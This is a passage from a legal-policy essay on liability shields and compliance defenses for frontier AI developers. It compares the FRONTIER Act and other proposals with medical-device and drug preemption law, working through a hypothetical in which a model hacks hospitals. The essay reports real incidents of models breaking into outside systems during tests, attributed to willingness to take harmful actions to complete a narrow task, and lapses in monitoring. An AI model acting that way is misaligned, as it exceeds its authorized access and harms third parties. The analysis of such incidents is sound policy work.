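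For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Such a developer must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The FDA applies a similar test to high-risk devices, and under both tests a very useful model or device can pass even if it is dangerous.

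The verifier must report at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether those steps are enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

The bill is less clear about what happens when the verifier finds a serious weakness but no imminent danger. It penalizes developers that fail to hire a verifier, cooperate with it or report their response, but it sets no express penalty for rejecting the recommended fix. Bullock criticized the earlier draft for a similar gap. The Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action, but a court might question whether the bill authorizes such a requirement. So a verifier has less control over a developer than the FDA has over the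 maker of a high-risk device.

The bill protects better against lenient verifiers than Ball's plan does. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it passed turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Under Secretary can also order a second assessment to check the first one's findings. The bill gives developers no legal protection, so they would not lose any if a verifier's license were revoked.

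### Why the verifier would get immunity

Instead, the bill protects the verifier. If the verifier had a license when it assessed a model, nobody could sue it over losses from a catastrophe that the model caused. The only exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct, for which the victims or their representatives could sue in federal court.

That claim would be very hard to win. The plaintiff must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and cannot get discovery until the court has had a chance to rule on a motion to dismiss. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct, which requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, from the statute that protects makers of pandemic vaccines. A verifier that acted consistently with its obligations under the bill and the regulations would defeat the claim as a matter of law,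 even if its conclusion was terribly wrong.

This is a compliance defense, but the case for it is much stronger than for one based on a developer's own framework. A verifier drafts a plan setting out its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate before granting the license. The verifier must then follow the plan or risk losing the license. This process comes fairly close to the combination of statute, review and binding result that protected Medtronic's catheter.

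There is also a practical case for protecting verifiers from liability. A verifier might earn a few million dollars from a developer whose model could cause billions in damage. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for implants when faced with a similar mismatch, and verifiers might likewise refuse to enter the market. Injured people could still sue the developer, which designed the model and profited from it, but they would lose most from the protection when the developer could not pay.

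The protection still seems broader than necessary. Someone who lost only property could never sue the verifier, even for deliberate misconduct. The vaccine statute created a compensation program alongside its immunity, but the FRONTIER Act creates none. Capping verifiers' damages and requiring them to carry insurance might keep them in business while still giving them some reason to avoid serious mistakes.

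| Proposal | Who checks the developer? | Against what standard? | Who gains protection from tort claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | A licensed private body | The body's own published standards | The developer, for misuse by others |
| California SB 813 | A private body that the Attorney General designates | The body's own plan | The developer, for injury and property damage |
| RISE Act | Professionals who use the model | Their professional judgment | The developer, for errors in professional use |
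| FRONTIER Act, large developers | An independent auditor | The developer's own framework | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | That auditor and a licensed verifier | The framework, and whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The verifier |

### Whether the FRONTIER Act would end tort suits by accident

The bill has no clause about tort claims against developers, but its preemption clause, section 9, could still affect them. In *Riegel*, a preemption clause that had no reference to lawsuits ended most suits over approved medical devices.

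Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding incident reporting, outside auditing and verification, or disclosure of information about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes like those in California, New York and Illinois. An exception would let states keep "generally applicable" laws and other requirements that do not "target" AI developers.

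A developer would rely on the word "requirement", which the Supreme Court held in *Riegel* covers tort duties. The word "new" would help plaintiffs less than it seems to, because a clause limited to obligations that states create in the future would miss the existing state laws it is supposed to displace. A court might therefore read "new" as "additional to the federal rules", which is close to the wording of the device clause.

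Plaintiffs could answer that "other requirement" comes at the end of a list of things that legislatures and agencies issue. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a ban on any state boat-safety "law or regulation" did not reach common-law claims. Because section 9 adds "other requirement", the case helps plaintiffs only a little.

The exception gives plaintiffs a much better argument, because it also uses the word "requirement." If that word does not include tort duties, section 9 does not apply to them. If it does, the exception covers tort duties that apply generally and do not target AI developers, such as the duty to take reasonable care, which applies to everyone. The Court rejected the Riegels' similar argument that New York's tort duties were general, but the device statute had no comparable exception.

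The developer would then have to argue that a verdict against it targets AI developers in practice. Bullock notes that courts applying preemption clauses look at how a state rule functions, so that legislatures cannot evade the clauses through clever drafting. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court blocked a California ban on selling certain meat because it functioned as a command to slaughterhouses. But a jury applying ordinary negligence law to an AI company is not evading a preemption clause, so this argument should usually fail. The argument would have a better chance against a special rule for AI, such as the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposed, but only if the rule fell within one of the three areas.

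The limit to three areas gives plaintiffs further protection. A claim that a developer released a dangerous model, or set its threshold too high, is not about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Three kinds of claim are more exposed:

- that the developer should have warned people about what the model could do;
- that a reasonable developer would have hired outside experts to test it;
- that the developer should have reported a dangerous incident to the authorities.

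The exception should save these as well, but developers would have a reason to litigate the question for years.

*Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee memo opposing an earlier federal proposal, shows how much the wording of an exception matters. The proposal would have stopped states from enforcing laws "regulating" AI for ten years. It listed "civil liability" among the requirements it could block, and spared generally applicable laws only if they treated AI the same as other systems with "comparable functions". The memo argued that this exception was useless because AI usually replaces a person, not a comparable machine. Some of the memo's warnings were overstated, but the proposal's text gave developers a serious argument against tort claims. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill in July 2025. The exception in the FRONTIER Act does not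 include the condition about comparable systems.

### What other federal proposals would do to tort claims

The White House wants to give developers much of the protection in Ball's plan without requiring certification. The National Policy Framework it published on March 20, 2026, recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, objects that the line between a product's design and a user's conduct is blurry for generative AI, because both shape the output. When a criminal gets past weak safeguards, the victim will blame the design for harm that the developer blames on the criminal. Tran thinks courts can probably resolve such disputes with existing doctrines, but fears that states would avoid writing ambitious safety laws if Congress adopted the recommendation.

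In June, OpenAI took a different position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which calls for yearly audits, mandatory government testing that could not block a release, and preemption of state laws on the same frontier risks. On liability, it proposes preserving accountability for severe harms and avoiding "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for a narrower shield. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this a stance rather than a standard. OpenAI's proposal does not settle who could sue, what care a developer owes, or whether complying with the federal rules would end a claim or only serve as evidence of care.

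On October 16, Politico published a confidential copy of Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would require outside evaluators and preempt state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. But it sets no licensing standards and would let evaluators certify themselves, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Developers could also pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

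Neither article reports a shield against damages claims. Hashim describes a limit on state courts, but it applies to orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, not to damages. The effect on tort suits would depend on the preemption clause, whose wording Anthropic has conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to revise.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have led talks on a federal duty of care that would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The plan would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether injured people could sue over a breach of the duty or only the government could enforce it. If only the government could enforce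 it, and the bill also displaced state negligence claims, victims would be worse off despite the new duty.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that following a federal regime should create no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability under state law, and that Congress should preserve common-law claims. The group wants the government to set the standards and to check compliance itself until a private market for that work develops. Juries could still treat compliance as evidence of care, as they do now. The proposal might be too strict if a regulator ever forbade a developer to add a safeguard, because the developer could then owe damages for obeying.

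By October, some members of Congress wanted to make suits easier. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a way for people harmed by AI to seek damages. Since Trahan also backed the FRONTIER Act, it seems unlikely that she meant section 9 to end such suits, although a court would give more weight to the text than to one sponsor's later bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy went further for one type of harm. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that their bill would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents.

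Congress had enacted none of these proposals by November 10, 2026. Democrats had just won control of both chambers and were preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability for after they take over in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will expire and need to be reintroduced.

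## One AI accident under each of these rules

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework and follows it. Its new model scores below the framework's threshold for cyberattack capability, so the developer releases it in January. In April, engineers notice that the model has twice broken into outside computers while checking a customer's network for weaknesses. The framework requires extra safeguards only when a model crosses a threshold in testing, so the engineers file a note and leave the model as it is. In June, while working unsupervised for another customer, the model breaks into several hospitals' networks and disables them. Twelve patients die, and the damage comes to $300 million.

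Unlike in the earlier hospital case, no criminal is to blame. The April break-ins resemble real events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in documents about earlier models.

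### Can the families sue the developer?

For the medical and pesticide rules, suppose legislators have written equivalent laws for AI. An AI agency replaces the FDA or the EPA, and the safety framework replaces the device's specifications or the product's label.

| Rule | Can the families sue the developer? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Yes | A jury may find that a careful developer would have acted in April |
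| Illinois SB 3444, 12 deaths | Yes | The harm is too small for the shield |
| Illinois SB 3444, 120 deaths | Only if the developer was reckless | The developer followed its own protocol up to the release |
| Premarket approval | Mostly no | The agency reviewed this model and bound the developer to the approved version |
| 510(k) clearance | Yes | The agency found only that the model was equivalent to an older one |
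| Brand-name drugs | Yes | The developer could have added safeguards in April without permission |
| Generic drugs | No | The developer had to copy another company's framework |
| Pesticide labels | Not over the framework, but perhaps over the model's design | The agency approved the framework, and states may not add to it |
| Michigan's drug statute, 1996–2024 | No | The agency approved the model, and the developer kept to the approval |
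| FRONTIER Act | Yes | The bill has no shield for developers and spares generally applicable state law |

A "yes" means only that the claim can go ahead. In a negligence suit, the families would still have to show what a careful developer would have done in April, such as stopping the model from connecting to unfamiliar networks, and that this would have prevented the June attack. The April break-ins would help them a good deal, because they show that the developer could have foreseen an attack like the one in June. The developer's compliance with its own framework would be weak evidence that it had been careful.

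Under the Illinois bill, victims would have a harder time suing over the same conduct once the harm is large enough. The shield begins at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. The families of 120 victims would have to prove recklessness, and their case would depend heavily on the engineers' note. They would have a good chance if an engineer wrote that the model might attack a hospital and a manager ignored it, but would probably lose if the note dismissed the break-ins as a harmless glitch. In an ordinary negligence suit, that dismissal could itself be the careless act.

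Under the premarket-approval rule, the families might have one claim left. If the developer had a duty to report the April break-ins to the agency and didn't, some courts would allow a claim for failure to report, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Stengel*. Others would reject it, as Arizona's highest court did in *Conklin*. Where a court allowed the claim, the families would still have to prove that a report in April would have led to action by June.

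The brand-name rule gives the families a much simpler argument. The break-ins were new information, and the developer could have tightened its safeguards the same day. To escape liability, it would have to show that it had told the agency everything and that the agency had refused the stricter safeguards. Under the generic rule, the developer would not have to show that it had asked for them. The families also could not rely on the argument that it could have withdrawn the model, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Bartlett*.

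The FRONTIER Act also has a size threshold, but it affects the verifier's liability. The U.S. House text gives a licensed verifier immunity from claims over the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" and defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses. If the accident killed 12 people, their families could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized and sue the verifier as well, although they would have to convince a court that the verifier owed them a duty of care. If it killed 120, the families could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct.

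### Why some rules end the claim

In the 12-death case, four of the rules end the families' main claim. Under three of them (premarket approval, pesticide labels and Michigan's statute), an agency has already judged whether the product or its label was good enough. Under the generic rule, the law barred the company from doing what the families say it should have done.

Both are respectable reasons to stop a lawsuit. In the first situation, someone other than the defendant has already considered roughly the question the jury would face. In the second, it would be unfair to make a company pay for obeying the law. Neither reason applies to SB 3444, because nobody else would have judged the developer's protocol and no law would have stopped it from doing more.

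The April break-ins show a weakness in the first reason. The agency approved the model before January, so it could not have considered them. Its approval would still block most of the families' claims, even though nobody outside the company had ever considered the evidence behind those claims. The brand-name rule handles this better because it depends on what the company knew and could have done when the evidence appeared. Under that rule, though, juries in different states may reach different conclusions about a framework that the agency has studied closely, as Justice Alito warned in *Levine*.

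The rules also differ in how much they reward a developer for reporting problems. Suppose the developer had reported the break-ins in April and asked to restrict the model, and the agency had refused. The developer would then have a good defense under the brand-name rule, and the families would lose their failure-to-report claim under the premarket-approval rule. Under Michigan's statute, as the Sixth Circuit read it, the report would make little difference, because even a developer that hid the break-ins would keep its immunity unless the agency itself found fraud.

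### Six tests for a compliance defense

The differences between these rules suggest six questions to ask before a standard becomes a defense:

1. Who has the final say over what the standard requires? Medtronic drafted the specifications for its catheter, but the FDA decided whether they were good enough.
2. How closely did the reviewer examine this product? Medtronic won over a catheter that the FDA had approved and lost over a pacemaker lead that the FDA had only cleared.
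3. Does the result bind the company? Medtronic could not redesign the catheter without permission, whereas SB 3444 would have let a developer rewrite its protocol a week before launch.
4. Could the company lawfully have done better on its own? Diana Levine and Debbie Schork were injured by the same drug, but only the maker of Levine's version could have strengthened the warning.
5. Did the company have to report new evidence of danger, and did it? Merck could use the FDA's refusal as a defense only if it had fully informed the agency.
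6. Who pays the injured people if they cannot sue? Congress created a compensation program for people injured by vaccines but not for people injured by approved devices.

The courts did not weigh all six equally. The first three largely explain the device and pesticide rulings, while the fourth explains most of the drug cases. The fourth matters much less once Congress has written an express preemption clause, as *Durnell* showed. None of the rulings depended on the sixth, which is mainly a question for legislators, but it matters to the families because a shield without a compensation program would leave them to bear the loss.

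### What AI frameworks contain, and who can change them

Current AI frameworks do badly on the first test because each developer decides what its own framework requires. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French research group, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

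These scores measure documents, and a company may take more care than its document promises. But a shield based on a framework would also depend on the document. Comparing a developer with others would not help much if the best practices from the whole industry, combined, cover about half of what the researchers looked for.

Developers also change their commitments. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the policy's third version abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had added a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on its internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes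 as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei has a point about managing risk, because a company should be able to change its plans quickly when it learns something new. But this is also a good reason not to make the plan a legal standard, since a court cannot really hold a company to a standard the company is free to rewrite.

If a statute protected any developer that followed its framework, a developer with two frameworks would rely on the weaker one. In the June accident, the stricter framework might have required the engineers to act in April, while the weaker one let them file a note instead.

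Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists other changes since its previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, though these are not necessarily laxer. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework more clearly allows weaker safeguards. It lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, although OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. With a shield, a careless competitor could therefore lower the standard that OpenAI had to meet in court. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury could still find that both companies had been careless.

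### What outside reviewers have found

The second test concerns review, and AI developers have recently allowed much more of it. Some of the best public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models and has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR then reviewed Anthropic's planned changes.

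METR's October review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. That conclusion may therefore not hold for the next, more capable model.

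The reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight". It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text but did neither. The review is closer to 510(k) clearance than to premarket approval. In one way it is weaker than 510(k) clearance, because Medtronic could not stop the FDA from publishing its opinion of a pacemaker lead.

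METR had much better access for its next review, which covered automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July.

This disagreement matters for any compliance defense because it shows that a developer and a well-informed reviewer can look at much of the same data and reach different conclusions about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under a shield, a judge would have to settle that question, possibly without all the evidence, before the families could reach a jury.

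Outsiders would have had trouble settling it here. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. But the public version of its own report was also more confident than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

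Families suing over an AI accident could face the same obstacle as the Sprint Fidelis patients, who received FDA files with the specifications blacked out.

### What the embedded assessors can do

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access to its systems similar to what employees have. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) discusses what this means for independent oversight. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each with a set scope. The four organizations can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

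In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. According to Gyges, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

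The objection about authority is sound. The FDA can keep a device off the market, while METR can only publish its concerns, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement. But the reviews have some use. Anthropic found one of its four break-ins only because it was assembling records to share with METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had missed a set of tests in which models had internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

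So outside review can improve safety without being strong enough to support a liability shield. METR's team might have persuaded the developer to restrict the model if it had seen the note about the April break-ins, but the developer could have refused and still complied with its framework.

The third test, whether the standard binds, also requires someone to find out whether the company is following it, which even the company may not know. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. The gap was relevant to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosure from the same document, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources.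 Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, which did not necessarily break its framework. But they suggest that even a developer's honest statement that it followed its safety measures needs checking.

### Would a regulator have heard about the April break-ins?

Developers have no excuse under the fourth test, because nothing prevents them from doing more than their own frameworks require. The fifth test, which concerns reporting new evidence, is more complicated.

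In Illinois, the developer probably would not have had to report the April break-ins. SB 315, the framework law that the state passed in place of SB 3444, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But according to the summary in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-ins hurt nobody. The developer would have had to report them if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into the wrong computers without hiding anything would not meet that description.

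The FRONTIER Act would come closer to requiring a report. It lists loss of control as a critical safety incident even if it injures no one, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. But the developer could argue that it never lost control, since it could have switched the model off at any time.

The bill's rules for verifiers would provide a second chance to catch the problem. If new information convinces a verifier that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, the verifier must send the government a supplemental report within seven days. The developer must then respond within another seven days. That would leave several weeks to act before the June attack. But the developer must provide records on request, and the verifier might not know to ask for a note about two odd break-ins.

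A reporting deadline also does little good if nobody notices the incident. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened. The break-in that Anthropic's first search missed took place in January 2026, and the company did not identify it until August.

On the sixth test, no program compensates people injured by AI, and neither SB 3444 nor the FRONTIER Act would create one. This matters less if the families can sue the developer and it can pay. With a shield, they would depend on their own insurance and whatever they could recover from the hospitals or the customer that was using the model.

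### Do AI models change too fast for the comparison?

AI models change much faster than medical devices, so a shield based on a single review would soon cover models that the regulator had not examined. Fast change is also a problem for premarket approval itself, because a long review of every update could hold back useful improvements, including safety fixes.

Sharkey argues that product liability has already adapted to cars, mass-produced goods and online commerce, in reply to critics who think a technology that keeps learning needs an entirely new kind of regulation. Lawsuits can also produce information while regulators are still working out what to require. Sharkey's example is fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. When the practice was new, too little was known about the danger to groundwater for anyone to design ideal rules.

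That supports keeping tort claims available during the early years of a technology. But learning from lawsuits works best when the early accidents are small. Developers could learn from lawsuits over the June attack to take break-ins seriously, whereas a first accident that killed thousands of people would be a terrible way to learn. So the speed of AI is a reason to add regulation to liability rather than to remove liability.

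Fast change does help developers in one respect. A jury hearing the case three years later might find the significance of the April break-ins obvious and forget how little anyone knew at the time. A dated framework and test results from the time could correct for this. That is a reason to let the jury consider compliance as evidence, as ordinary negligence law already does.

### Third parties and inexperienced regulators

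Another objection is that harm from AI often involves someone else's actions. The same is true of harm from medical products. Charles Riegel's doctor inflated the catheter beyond the pressure on its label, and a physician assistant injected Diana Levine with more than the recommended dose. Courts already have rules for dividing responsibility between a manufacturer and the people who use its products.

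Unlike a doctor, who has training and usually malpractice insurance, a criminal is trying to cause harm and probably cannot pay for it. Developers can fairly argue that they should not be liable for every crime someone commits with a general-purpose model. That argument supports a limited defense for misuse that reasonable safeguards would not have stopped. The defense would not help the developer in the June accident, because the customer had not asked the model to attack anyone.

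The victims' situation supports the opposite conclusion. Someone who receives a heart device accepts some risk in return for a likely benefit, usually after talking to a doctor. The patients in the hospitals had no dealings with the model and no chance to accept or refuse its risks.

No AI regulator has anything like the FDA's decades of experience. Under the FRONTIER Act, a newly created official would set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Sharkey quotes Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, as saying that leading AI companies wanted regulation but did not "really have good suggestions now on how to do it".

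Researchers have learned a good deal about testing models since Califf made that remark in 2023, but the tests keep becoming too easy for newer models. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, models now score too high on the company's best task-based tests of automated research for those tests to measure further progress.

This inexperience is a reason not to make a new agency's approval conclusive, since the case for deferring to the FDA rests on its expertise. Jurors know even less about AI than a new agency would, but they would hear from experts on both sides and would know about the April break-ins, which the agency did not know about when it approved the model. A jury's mistake would also mainly affect the parties to one lawsuit. But if the agency wrongly approved a weak framework and the law made its approval a shield, everyone the model injured would lose their claim.
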